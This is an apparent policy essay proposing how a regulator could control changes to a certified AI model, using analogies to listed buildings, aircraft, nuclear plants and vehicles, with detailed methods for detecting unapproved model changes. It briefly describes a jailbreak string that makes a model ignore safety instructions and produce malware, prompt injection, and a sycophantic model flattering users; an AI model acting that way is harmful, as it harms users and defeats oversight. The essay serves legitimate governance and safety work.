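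The result also depends on the data. In the same experiments, a set-up that never failed on one task failed in most runs after being adapted to a related task. A permission for Model A should therefore specify the kind and source of the training data as well as the method.

### An advance permission for Model A

Suppose the developer wants to fine-tune Model A every month so that it knows about recent events. The permission could read:

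The developer may release a monthly update without a separate application if:

1. it makes the update only by fine-tuning on news and reference works from the sources listed, with no more than 10²² computing operations in total since certification;
2. the update passes every screening test, with each certified safety property inside its limit when compared with the certified version;
3. the developer has made no more than three attempts at that month's update, and reports the results of all of them;
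4. the regulator has had the files and results for five working days and has not objected.

The permission ends after one year, or earlier if the regulator suspends it.

The second condition compares each update with the certified version because twelve small monthly shifts could otherwise add up to a large one. The fourth condition resembles the Port Sunlight notice, but is much quicker. Unlike the notice system that failed before 1968, it applies to a class of change the regulator has already consented to, and an update that fails a test is unlawful even if nobody at the regulator opens the file. The regulator should still rerun the tests on a few updates chosen at random.

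A permission like this would not have covered any of the developer's own changes between February and May. The February fine-tune was meant to alter refusals, and the code-running tool gave the model a way to act. Changes of that kind should still need a full application. But if permissions covered three of every four changes in the fortnightly example, the developer would apply once every eight weeks and have only one application pending at a time.

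While the regulator spends eight weeks on that application, the developer will release one or two monthly updates, so the version that receives consent will be slightly out of date. The developer should be able to merge the updates into that version and rerun the screening tests. It should need a new application only if the merged version fails them.

The regulator could also issue a general order allowing any developer to make changes that only restrict a model. It might let them switch off a tool, lower the limit on repeated requests or block a new attack at the filter, provided they notify the regulator the same day. Restrictions can do harm too, for example if a crude filter stops people from getting first-aid advice, so permission for each change should expire after a few weeks unless the developer applies to keep it. The order would let developers deal with many emergencies lawfully,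 without relying on a defence in court.

### Urgent works

Some repairs can't wait for any procedure. If a lorry hits a listed house and leaves a gable leaning over the pavement, the owner may have to take part of it down that afternoon. Section 9(3) of the *Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990* gives the owner a defence to prosecution, but only if the owner proves all four of these things:

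1. The works were urgently necessary for safety or health, or to preserve the building.
2. Repair, or temporary support or shelter, was not a practicable way to achieve this. If props would have held the gable, the owner should have used props.
3. The works were the minimum immediately necessary. The owner can take down the loose brickwork but not the sound wall beside it, however convenient that would be.
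4. The owner gave the council written notice, justifying the works in detail, as soon as reasonably practicable.

An owner who relies on the defence acts without consent and bears the risk that a court will later reject the defence. That risk discourages owners from using an emergency as an excuse, but it could also make a cautious owner hesitate when quick action is needed.

Suppose that on a Friday night a researcher shows Model A's developer a string of characters that makes the model ignore its safety instructions. People are already using the string to get working malware. The January tests missed this flaw, so restoring the certified version would not help. The developer can block the exact string at the filter within an hour, but attackers will vary it. By Sunday the developer could fine-tune the model to resist the whole family of attacks. Fine-tuning would change what the model refuses,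 so it would normally need consent.

An equivalent defence could read:

It is a defence to prove that:

1. the change was urgently necessary to prevent or stop serious harm, including harm from a security flaw;
2. it was not practicable to do this by restoring a certified version, restricting access, or suspending the affected feature;
3. the change was the minimum immediately necessary;
4. before release, the altered version passed such of the screening tests as there was time to run;
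5. the person sent the regulator the altered files, the test results and a written justification within 24 hours of release; and
6. the person applied for consent within seven days, and withdrew the change if the regulator refused it.

The second condition concerns temporary measures, the equivalent of propping up a building. On Friday night the developer should block the string and perhaps suspend the model's code-writing. If those measures contain the problem, the developer has no defence for releasing the Sunday fine-tune without consent. But any judgement of whether suspension is "practicable" has to take account of the harm it would do. If hospitals or emergency services depend on the model, switching it off for a week could be worse than a hurried repair.

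Under the third condition, a developer that adds a new feature to an urgent update loses the defence for the whole update. Software companies commonly release security fixes and ordinary improvements together, so they would have to release them separately to rely on the defence.

The fourth and sixth conditions have no counterpart in section 9(3). A developer can usually run several hours of automated tests on a fine-tune, whereas a gable may fall before anyone can study it. Without those tests, a rushed fix may create a new vulnerability. A developer can also restore the previous files in full, which an owner cannot do with original brickwork, so the emergency version need not become permanent. The regulator should decide these applications ahead of all others and keep the details confidential until the flaw can no longer be exploited.

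OpenAI's response to the sycophantic GPT-4o shows how the defence might apply. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on the Monday. If that version had been certified, restoring it would have needed no consent. The Sunday rewrite would have depended on the defence, and on whether a few days of flattery and encouraged impulsiveness counted as serious harm. For some users it may have, and a court would probably have been sympathetic, but OpenAI could not have been certain of that when it rewrote the prompt.

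## Finding unauthorised changes and undoing them

A developer that relies on the urgent-change defence must send the regulator the altered files within a day. But if a developer changes Model A without consent and doesn't report it, the regulator has to find the change, prove it and get it reversed. English councils have wide powers to do this for listed buildings, but they rarely prosecute, and they probably miss much of the work that owners do indoors.

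### The offence in court

Under section 9 of the *Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990*, the Crown Court can punish unauthorised works, or a breach of a condition, with up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Magistrates can impose only shorter prison terms, but since March 2015 they have also been able to impose unlimited fines. When setting a fine, the court must consider how much the offender has gained, or is likely to gain, from the offence.

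A 1986 case about a Grade II building in Wimpole Street, London, established that ignorance of the listing is no defence. The case arose from what Estates Gazette called "an unfortunate misunderstanding", but the court held that the offence is one of strict liability, meaning that guilt does not depend on what the defendant knew or intended. In *Regina v Major Sandhu*, a 1996 appeal by a man accused of going beyond his consent, the Court of Appeal therefore held that the trial judge should not have admitted the prosecution's evidence that the defendant meant to break the rules. The evidence was irrelevant to guilt and could only be prejudicial to him.

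An offender's intentions do affect the sentence. Bath & North East Somerset Council's *Two companies fined total of £190k for unauthorised Grade I listed building* (2025) describes a case at 4 Wood Street, part of a terrace that John Wood the Elder built between 1729 and 1734. In July 2022 Knight Frank, a property firm with a lease there, thought the timber floor joists were unsafe and proposed replacing them. The council's conservation officer advised that any work affecting historic fabric needed consent. Knight Frank had a contractor, Emery Brothers, replace the floor structure anyway. The council found out on a site visit in February 2023.

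The two companies first argued that the work had been urgent. After the council commissioned expert evidence on that point, they argued instead that the work had not affected the building's character. The judge convicted both, fining Knight Frank £120,000 for recklessness and Emery Brothers £70,000 for negligence. They also had to pay the council's costs of £60,000.

A few days earlier, another judge had fined a London homeowner £48,000 for lining the cellar of an eighteenth-century Grade II* house with concrete. According to Camden Council's *Camden successfully prosecutes resident for unauthorised building works* (2025), the concrete permanently hid the historic brickwork. The judge found that the owner, who had experience of property development, was "reckless in failing to ask" whether she needed permission.

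Strict liability would be fair for the developer that holds Model A's certificate, because it can compare its own files with the certified ones at any time. But if the statute relied on strict liability alone, the developer's internal messages might be inadmissible in an English trial. A separate, more serious offence of knowingly releasing an unapproved version would make those messages relevant.

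### Few prosecutions and unseen interiors

There seems to be no official annual count of listed-building prosecutions. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*, the ministry said it keeps no central record of heritage crime as a category. But it gave a separate code for the listed-building offence, so someone with access to the court data could probably count the cases.

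The best substitute is a database of prosecutions that conservation officers set up in 1996. IHBC's *Practical Guidance for bringing Listed Building Prosecutions* (2017) reported that it held nearly 250 cases, or about twelve a year. Councils make more than 2,000 listed-building decisions for each recorded prosecution. The true number is higher, because IHBC has learned of some cases almost by accident and suspects that councils are not reporting them all.

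Bob Kindred, who maintains the database, blames the shortage of cases on time and money in *Heritage Protection Enforcement*, since enforcement is slow and councils have lost specialists. In *Landowner fined for making unauthorised changes to listed building*, Tower Hamlets Council calls prosecution a last resort and says it settles most planning breaches by negotiation or by approving the work afterwards. Kindred still considers the penalties an effective deterrent if councils have the resources to police the system.

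A low number of prosecutions could also mean that most owners comply, but councils can't easily tell. A passer-by may notice a new front window but not a missing staircase. According to *Historic Interiors*, officials rarely inspect the inside of a building when they list it, so there may be no record of what an owner has removed. The *Unauthorised Alterations Fact Sheet* from LPOC, a club for owners of listed buildings, warns that even a substantial survey can miss old work in a loft or basement. Knight Frank had told the council what it wanted to do, which gave officers a good reason to look at the floor.

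### Fingerprints, logs, inspectors and whistleblowers

An AI regulator would have a better starting record, because the certificate identifies exactly what Model A was in January. The easiest way to check a later version is to compare its file's fingerprint with the original's. With SHA-256, a common fingerprinting method, the chance that an altered file has the same fingerprint as the original is about one in 10⁷⁷, so a match practically proves that the file is the certified one. The comparison doesn't measure the size or effect of a change, though. And even if the file an inspector checks is the certified one, customers may be getting their answers from a different file.

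A change log would help the regulator establish what was running and when. For each release, the developer would record the date, the fingerprint of every certified component and the name of the person who approved it. Each entry would also include a fingerprint of the previous entry:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the fingerprinting method. Suppose the developer sends the regulator the latest code, hₙ, every evening. If anyone later rewrites an old entry, every code after it will change and the regulator's copies will no longer match. The log cannot reveal a change that nobody entered, and since the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt bypassed review, a log that staff filled in by hand might have missed it. The developer's release software should write the entries automatically.

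Inspectors can check the log against the machines. English officers have a statutory right to enter a listed building at a reasonable time, and can get a warrant if necessary. IHBC tells them to visit quickly, take dated photographs and write down every conversation while they remember it. AI inspectors would need a similar right to enter data centres and read fingerprints from running servers. They need not check every server. If 5% of Model A's servers run an altered version and inspectors choose 59 servers at random, their chance of finding at least one altered copy is

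1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

An inspection provides evidence only about the day it takes place, so the regulator would still depend on the log for the rest of the year.

Staff may know why somebody made a change and whether a manager realised it needed consent, which files and fingerprints seldom show. California's SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an unapproved fine-tune may not be one of them, so a consent rule should protect any employee or contractor who reports a suspected breach in good faith. Whistleblowers can add to the technical checks but can't replace them, because some reports will be mistaken and some breaches will go unreported.

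### Comparing answers from outside

These methods all need access to the developer's systems or help from its staff. Other tests only require sending a model prompts and reading its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the present form of the problem, in which a tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the service under test, then works out whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

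A model's answers vary because the software picks words at random, so the tester has to compare the variation between the two sets with the variation inside each. The most effective version of the test counts how often two answers have the same token, or word-piece, in the same position. Let a be the average share of matching positions for two answers from the trusted copy, b the share for two answers from the service, and c the share when one answer comes from each. The distance between them is

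D = a + b − 2c.

Suppose a and b are both 0.30 and c is 0.24. D is then 0.12, whereas it should be close to zero for two identical models. To see whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and calculate D again. After repeating this many times, the tester concludes that the models differ if fewer than 5% of the random splits gave a distance of at least 0.12.

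Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts made from Wikipedia excerpts, with about ten answers to each. In simulations, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as compressing or watermarking the model. In summer 2024, they tested 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

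The fine-tuning result is the most useful one for a consent rule. The researchers trained a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code. After a single pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, using prompts that had nothing to do with code. A regulator may therefore be able to detect a fine-tune without guessing its subject.

Later methods look at other features of the answers. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features such as word counts and the proportion of long words. This method detected subtle prompt injection, in which somebody slips new instructions into the text a model receives, so it might also help detect an altered system prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) examines companies that serve published models and may store the weights less precisely to save money. Its experiments include cases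 where only some of the answers come from the less precise version. A regulator would face the same problem if a developer gave an unapproved version to a small group of users.

The cost of detecting changes has fallen very quickly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that averaging the probabilities a service reports for a single token of output could detect one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. Most services don't report these probabilities, but a regulator could make Model A's developer supply them.

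Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, managed without the probabilities by looking for prompts that leave a model almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. If the two tokens have equal scores, the software picks each half the time at any temperature. Suppose a tiny fine-tune then raises one score by 0.01. The probability of that token becomes

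1 / (1 + exp(−0.01 / T)).

At T = 1 this is 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 600,000 answers from each version to reliably detect the difference. At T = 0.001 it is 99.995%, and a dozen answers would be enough.

Chauvin and colleagues checked each service with up to five of these prompts, asking each one three times. If the model has not changed and every prompt is still an even choice between two answers, the three answers to one prompt will agree a quarter of the time by chance. They will agree on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. Over 23 days, the researchers monitored 53 services and found lasting changes in eight. One company had publicly announced its change, which redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents a year for each service.

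The method doesn't work on every service. A larger search found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 services, and two of the others hid the first token of output. A bigger problem for a prosecutor is that a new chip, a software library or a routing error can also alter a model's answers. The paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point and went undetected for weeks.

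A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if Model A never changed, so the regulator should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. It could check the log for an approved update, have the developer run the certified version on the same hardware, and send inspectors if the difference remained. It would still need the screening tests to find out whether the change had affected safety, because a shift in wording can be harmless. Outside testers have no trusted copy of a private model to compare with, so the regulator should also collect a large set of answers from Model A in January.

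### Enforcement notices and later owners

*Part I Listed Buildings* of the 1990 Act allows an English council that discovers unauthorised work to issue an enforcement notice, whether or not it prosecutes. A notice can require the owner to restore the building to its former state or, if the owner departed from a consent, to complete the work as approved. If restoration would be impracticable or undesirable, the council can order other work to lessen the damage.

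A council can issue an enforcement notice at any time, and the duty to comply falls on whoever owns the building when the notice's deadline passes. If a previous owner removed a staircase without consent in 1990, the present owner may have to replace it. Failing to comply is a crime, and a court can convict the owner again if the failure continues. The council can also do the work itself and charge the current owner, who may be able to recover the money from the person responsible for the unauthorised work.

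LPOC reports many cases in which owners have paid tens of thousands of pounds to correct work they did not do. It wants the law to release owners from responsibility for alterations that are more than ten years old and predate their ownership. But the present rule gives buyers a reason to look for breaches, and Somerset Council's *Unauthorised works to listed buildings* warns them to check before buying that all alterations have consent.

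For Model A, the duty to restore the certified version should likewise fall on whoever is running the altered one. A company that bought the software firm would have to withdraw an unapproved legal version even if it had known nothing about it. This is less harsh than the rule for buildings, since replacing files usually costs much less than replacing a roof. A time limit would serve little purpose, because an altered model does not become less dangerous to its users over time.

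English enforcement notices are too slow for AI. Thanet District Council's *£50,000 fine for unauthorised work to listed building in Westgate-on-Sea* concerns an owner who removed timber sash windows. The council served its notice in 2015, and magistrates did not convict him of ignoring it until December 2021. An appeal also suspends a notice, so an altered version of Model A could answer millions of questions while a tribunal decided whether the change was lawful.

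Councils have faster powers for urgent cases. A temporary stop notice takes effect as soon as the council displays it on the building, and can halt work for up to 56 days. A court can also grant an injunction, even before a breach happens. An AI stop notice should require the developer to return to the certified version immediately and argue about the change afterwards. In England, the council must compensate people with an interest in the building for losses from a stop notice if the work was lawful. Fear of paying compensation was one reason councils did so little before 1968. For a frontier model, compensation could reach tens of millions of dollars. An AI statute should cap compensation or limit it to notices that the regulator had no reasonable grounds to issue.

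### Consent granted afterwards

Section 8(3), in *Part I Listed Buildings*, lets a council approve unauthorised work after the fact. An enforcement notice then no longer requires the owner to undo the work, but the consent is not backdated, so the council can still prosecute for the original offence.

An AI regulator also needs the power to approve changes after they have been made. If it would have approved the April system prompt, permanently banning that prompt would help nobody. But the developer should have to withdraw the altered version while the regulator considers its application. Otherwise, developers could avoid the eight-week wait by making changes without permission.

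### Restoring the certified version

Restoring Model A is easy if the developer has kept the certified files. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o across a service with hundreds of millions of users. The files are also easy to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

The certificate should therefore require the developer to keep every certified version, including its system prompt, filters and connecting code, until the regulator agrees to its deletion. The regulator should also make the developer practise restoring a version before it urgently needs to. A second copy at another site would protect against losing the files, which retraining could not recreate, but it would also give thieves another place to steal them from.

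Sometimes restoring the January version will be a mistake, for instance if researchers have since found a serious security flaw in it. The regulator should then be able to order a different repair. When an English council orders alternative work because restoration is impracticable or undesirable, the law treats that work as having consent. An AI statute needs a similar clause, or the developer would break the law by obeying the order.

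Restoring the model does not undo what the altered version has already done. If the altered version wrote working malware, criminals can still use that malware after the model is restored.

### Published weights

No one can recall weights once they are published. Suppose the software company posts its legal version of Model A on a public website. The regulator could order the company and the website to remove the files, use fingerprints to find exact copies on other sites, and forbid businesses from using them. This would slow the spread, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them on their own machines, and the developer could not make them install a safety fix.

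IHBC describes a similar limit for buildings, where an enforcement notice can't bring back historic fabric that an owner has destroyed. It advises councils to consider prosecution in serious cases of this kind. An AI regulator could prosecute too, but that would do little for the people the published model had harmed. Publishing weights should therefore need its own consent, even if the developer changes nothing else. The tests for that consent should assume that some users will fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, because the regulator won't be able to stop them later.

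### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an unauthorised change to Model A would earn its developer $50 million, and the regulator catches and penalises one such change in ten. If G is the gain, p the chance of a penalty and F the size of the penalty, a developer that cares only about money will obey the rule only if

p × F > G,

so F must exceed $50 million / 0.1 = $500 million. The necessary fine falls quickly as enforcement improves.

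| Chance of a penalty | Fine must exceed | Annual turnover at which 3% would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $500 million | $16.7 billion |
| 1 in 4 | $200 million | $6.7 billion |
| 1 in 2 | $100 million | $3.3 billion |
| 9 in 10 | $56 million | $1.9 billion |

The last column uses the EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes the Commission's power to impose it. With a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, the maximum would deter a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, which could lose $600 million, but not one with a turnover of $5 billion, which could lose $150 million. An actual fine could be much smaller.

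Fines under New York's RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a fine of that size would deter only changes worth less than $100,000 to the developer. Even if it were certain to be caught, a developer that gained $50 million from an unauthorised change would still be $49 million better off after paying the fine.

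Neither law punishes an unapproved change in itself. The EU can fine model providers for breaching duties such as documenting a model and assessing its systemic risk. A developer that added the May tool without assessing its risks might breach one of those duties. New York can fine developers that fail to publish a safety framework or to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer could do both and still change Model A every week without approval.

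The English rule on financial gain would not be enough either if courts used it only to take back the profit. A developer that gained $50 million from each of ten unauthorised changes, and was fined $50 million for the one the regulator caught, would still be $450 million ahead. The statute should let the court fine a developer several times its gain.

Raising the chance of a penalty is probably easier than raising the fine, because outside monitoring costs little. But detecting a change doesn't guarantee a penalty. Suppose outside tests detect 80% of unauthorised changes, inspectors confirm 70% of those, and the regulator wins a penalty in 60% of the confirmed cases. The overall chance of a penalty is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, and the fine would have to exceed about $149 million. Even perfect tests would raise that chance only to 42%, so the regulator also needs money for inspectors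 and lawyers.

A company may treat even a large fine as a business cost, but its managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. IHBC points out that English prosecutors can charge directors and employees as well as the company. An AI statute could let prosecutors charge anyone who approved a release knowing that it lacked consent. IHBC also warns that serving notices on overseas owners and taking them to court can use up a huge amount of time and money. If a developer has no local staff or assets, the regulator's most useful power may be to order local companies to stop selling access to the altered model.

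## Where a model differs from a building

Listing protects a building from changes by its owner, whereas certifying an AI model protects the public from the model. A council refuses to let a homeowner remove a Georgian staircase because other people value it. An AI regulator would stop Model A's developer from loosening a filter because the change might lead to people getting hurt.

Much of the consent procedure still works after this change of purpose, but heritage law's preference for keeping the existing fabric doesn't. An owner needs consent to demolish a listed house, but a developer should be free to withdraw Model A without asking a safety regulator, because a model that nobody can use can't hurt anyone. Customers who depend on it may deserve some notice.

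### What can't be undone

If the owner of a listed building destroys its staircase, a joiner can make a copy but can't recover the original timber. The developer of a certified AI model can undo an alteration exactly by restoring a saved copy of the original files. Any irreversible harm comes from what the altered model does before the developer restores the original, such as deleting a customer's database.

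An AI regulator can allow a change on trial, an option that a council lacks because nobody can remove a staircase for just a fortnight. The February fine-tune, for example, raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 1% to 2%, and the model receives 100,000 such requests a week. Detecting that rise takes about 2,300 harmful requests, during which the altered version gives about 23 extra harmful answers. If every user has the new version, detection takes about four hours, but restoring the old version takes another day and adds 143 more, for a total of about 166. If only 1% of users have it, detection takes about 16 days, but the day spent restoring adds only one or two, for a total of about 24. These figures assume that somebody marks every answer correctly as it comes in.

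Twenty-four offensive jokes may be acceptable if they show how a change behaves in real use, but twenty-four pieces of working malware are not. Being able to restore the old version therefore justifies lighter control where each failure does little damage. It is a poor reason to try out a change that could cause a disaster in a single conversation.

### When refusal is the dangerous choice

A council that refuses to let a mill owner cut through a floor usually preserves the floor, but an AI regulator that refuses an update to repair a security flaw leaves the flawed model in use. A model can also become less safe without any change to its files, because attackers find new ways round its safeguards and share them. Vehicle regulators face the same problem. *Software updates*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, calls adequate updates a matter of national and European interest because attacks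 on connected cars endanger other road users.

A certificate with fixed scores can make this worse. Suppose Model A gave harmful answers to 1% of the January attacks, and its certificate sets a limit of 2%. By June attackers have better methods. When the regulator tests with those, the certified version gives harmful answers 6% of the time and a proposed update does so 3% of the time. The update looks three times worse than the January score, although it would halve the current rate of harmful answers. The draft clause on deciding applications would make the regulator refuse the update for exceeding the limit, and the certified version would stay on sale.

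The regulator should therefore test both versions on the same day with the same attacks. The clause also needs an exception:

If the certified version now falls below a minimum in the certificate, the regulator may grant consent, for up to 90 days, to an altered version that also falls below that minimum but by less.

When a certified version falls far enough below its own standard to justify the exception, the regulator should also consider restricting it or taking it off sale.

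Officials may still lean towards refusal, because they will be publicly blamed if they approve an update that helps someone carry out an attack. If they refuse an update that would have fixed a flaw and an attacker then uses that flaw, people will mostly blame the attacker or the developer. It would help a little if the regulator had to publish, with each refusal, an estimate of the risk of leaving the model unchanged.

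### Buildings change too

A defender of the comparison could fairly object that this makes listed buildings sound as if they can't change. Consent is meant to manage change, and councils usually grant it. Refusing works can also destroy a building, because roofs rot and an empty mill decays faster than one full of flats. Owners in England have no general legal duty to keep listed buildings in repair, but a council can carry out urgent repairs and charge the owner, and in bad cases can try to buy the building compulsorily.

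The listed-building consent system handles 25,000 changes a year, so its procedure allows for change. But its standard differs from one for AI models because it favours keeping original material. Even when a council approves a new roof, its officers ask how many of the old timbers can stay.

In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, sailors replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the originals is left. Ferrario contrasts two ways of deciding whether it is still the same ship. On one view, an artefact stays the same only if it keeps the same parts. On the other, which comes from Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, what matters is the artefact's function, working principle and usual arrangement of parts, judged in its social setting. Heritage law leans towards the first view, which is why an identical new window can still need consent. But an airline passenger has no reason to care whether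 the plane's rivets are original, so a drafter setting the standard of approval for AI models will learn more from the rules for dangerous machines.

### Aircraft: major and minor changes

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out how the holder can alter the design. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. According to the FAA, the certificate holder must classify its own changes.

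The holder of a type certificate can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the holder must supply the data, show that the change and every area it affects meet the safety requirements, explain how it showed this, and certify compliance in writing. eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* lets the FAA require an application for a new certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is too extensive for either route.

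Aircraft rules separately class any voluntary change that may make certain aircraft louder as an "acoustical change", even if it is otherwise minor. Similar rules cover emissions and fuel efficiency. These rules support the separate limit for each of Model A's safety properties.

Unlike listing, aviation law also has a standard that changes over time. A change normally has to meet the requirements in force when the holder applies, which may be decades newer than the original design. Exceptions include areas the change doesn't affect and changes the FAA finds not significant. When judging significance, the agency considers the change together with all relevant earlier ones, so a holder can't avoid the newest rules by splitting a redesign into small steps. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Model A's code-running tool would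 be a significant change because the regulator certified the model on the assumption that it had no tools.

The exceptions give manufacturers a reason to keep modifying old designs. Boeing developed the 737 MAX as a change to a design the FAA had first certified in 1967, and some parts of it did not have to meet the newest standards. An AI rule that applied the current tests only to significant changes would likewise give a developer a reason to keep patching an old model and to call each patch insignificant. For a frontier model, the regulator could apply the current tests to every application, because running a new set of test questions costs much less than redesigning a cockpit.

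The FAA can also demand a design change. It can issue an airworthiness directive, which is a legal order to deal with an unsafe condition. If it also finds that the design has to change, the certificate holder must submit a suitable change when asked and, once the FAA approves it, make the details available to every operator of that type. English heritage law has no equivalent power to order a safer design for the public's sake, and a council that repairs a listed building does so to preserve it. An AI regulator needs such a power, and should be able to give Model A's developer a deadline for proposing a repair and make the developer share an approved repair with companies that run their own copies.

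Aircraft engineers can usually say which areas a change affects. A new galley changes the cabin's weight and balance but is unlikely to alter how the engines respond. Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning a model on code can change its answers about friendship. Until researchers can predict such effects, the "areas affected" by a fine-tune have to include everything the certificate covers.

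### Nuclear plants: eight reasons to ask

The operator of an American nuclear plant can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under section 50.59 of the federal nuclear rules (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), the operator compares the plant after the proposed change with its safety analysis report. The report describes the plant, the accidents the operator has analysed and the evidence that the plant could cope with them. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. The table combines two pairs of these criteria and suggests equivalents for Model A.

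| A plant operator must ask first if the change would | Model A's developer would have to ask first if the change would |
|---|---|
| More than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed | More than minimally increase a kind of harmful answer already tested for |
| More than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction | Make a filter or refusal more likely to fail |
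| More than minimally worsen the consequences of such an accident or malfunction | Make each failure more harmful, for instance by producing working malware instead of a vague description |
| Make possible a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result | Make possible a kind of harm that the January tests did not cover |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Exceed or alter a certified limit, such as a tool's access to the internet |
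| Depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis | Change the safety tests or the way the developer marks them |

If the operator decides it doesn't need to ask the NRC about a change, it must write down why. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and sends the NRC a summary of each change and its evaluation at least every 24 months. An English homeowner who decides new wiring won't affect the house's character doesn't have to record anything. The written evaluation is probably the most useful thing to borrow, because it lets an inspector challenge a decision not to apply. Reports on Model A should be monthly, since the developer may have replaced the model within 24 months.

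"More than minimal" needs a number. Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose Model A gives harmful answers 1% of the time and its limit is 2%. The first update could add 0.1 percentage points, the next 0.09, and so on. After *n* updates that each use the full allowance, the rate in per cent is

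2 − 0.9ⁿ.

After seven updates the rate is about 1.52%. It never reaches 2%, but about half the safety margin has gone without anyone outside the company agreeing to it. A limit on total change from the certified version, like Model A's trigger, would stop this sooner. The nuclear rule compares each new change with a report already updated to include the operator's earlier changes.

The criterion on methods of evaluation would close another gap. In a 1997 paper on the nuclear rule, NRC staff concluded that an operator can't justify a change by comparing results from two different methods. It has to apply the same valid method to the plant before and after the change. Suppose Model A's developer replaces the AI model that marks its safety tests. The January version scored 1% with the old marker, and the June version scores 0.9% with the new one, an apparent slight improvement. But if the January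 version scores 0.5% with the new marker, the June version's rate is nearly double.

On July 1, the NRC proposed relaxing the rule, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators use numerical risk estimates, including how often an accident is likely to damage the reactor core, to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment failure is minimal. The NRC would need to have found the operator's risk model acceptable in an earlier application, and the change would still have to preserve safety margins and backup protections.

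The proposal would also let operators change their methods of evaluation without separate approval, provided the NRC had approved their programme for checking that a method is credible. The NRC argues that operators currently need permission to use better software than the plant's original designers had. The complaint is sensible, and AI developers could make a similar one about outdated safety tests. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reports that on October 28 a different rule became the first major reactor change that the NRC finalised under the executive order behind this proposal, so the changes to section 50.59 were not final by then.

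An AI regulator should be slower than a nuclear regulator to accept risk estimates. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and can combine them into an estimate for the whole plant. No similar records exist for the chance that Model A helps someone carry out a serious attack, so a developer could give an estimate to three decimal places and still be guessing. The criterion about a different type of accident is also hard to copy. It works for nuclear plants because operators start from a fairly complete list of accidents. An AI developer could check only for the kinds of harm it already knew about, and then honestly report that its fine-tune created no new kind.

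Plant operators have also struggled to sort changes consistently. The NRC introduced the present criteria in 1999 because operators had applied the earlier ones differently. An AI regulator should expect similar inconsistency at first and publish worked examples.

### Vehicles: approving the update system

Cars now change after sale, much as AI models do. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, explains that manufacturers want to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already on the road, while regulators want the software to stay within the car's type approval. United Nations Regulation 156, which took effect on 22 January 2021 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021), deals with this by having an authority approve the manufacturer's system for managing updates.

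1. The manufacturer sets up procedures for recording software versions, finding out how they depend on one another and deciding which ones matter for type approval.
2. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits the system. If the system passes, the manufacturer gets a certificate, which lasts at most three years. The authority can check compliance at any time, as SecureWorld, a cybersecurity publisher, points out.
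3. Before each update, the manufacturer assesses whether the update affects the existing approval or requires an extension of it.
4. The manufacturer gives the relevant software an identification number, and must be able to show which versions the number covers. itemis, a company that sells compliance software, describes this duty and the assessment in step 3.
5. For an update sent over the air, the car must be in a safe state, the manufacturer must tell the user about the update, and a failed update must not disable the car. The testing company UL adds that it must be possible to restore the previous state.

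The third step means that most updates don't have to go to the regulator. An update to a car's music player can go ahead, while one that alters the brakes may need an extension to the car's approval. Heritage law seldom gives owners more freedom for being good at managing change. The closest equivalent is the exemption for churches, which depends on the denomination's procedures.

Model A's regulator could audit the developer's release process every year and, if the developer passes, let it use a faster route for routine changes. The audit would check whether the release software can bypass review, whether staff can restore the certified version, and whether the developer has correctly sorted a sample of past updates. The faster route would suit a developer that releases updates every fortnight much better than an eight-week application would.

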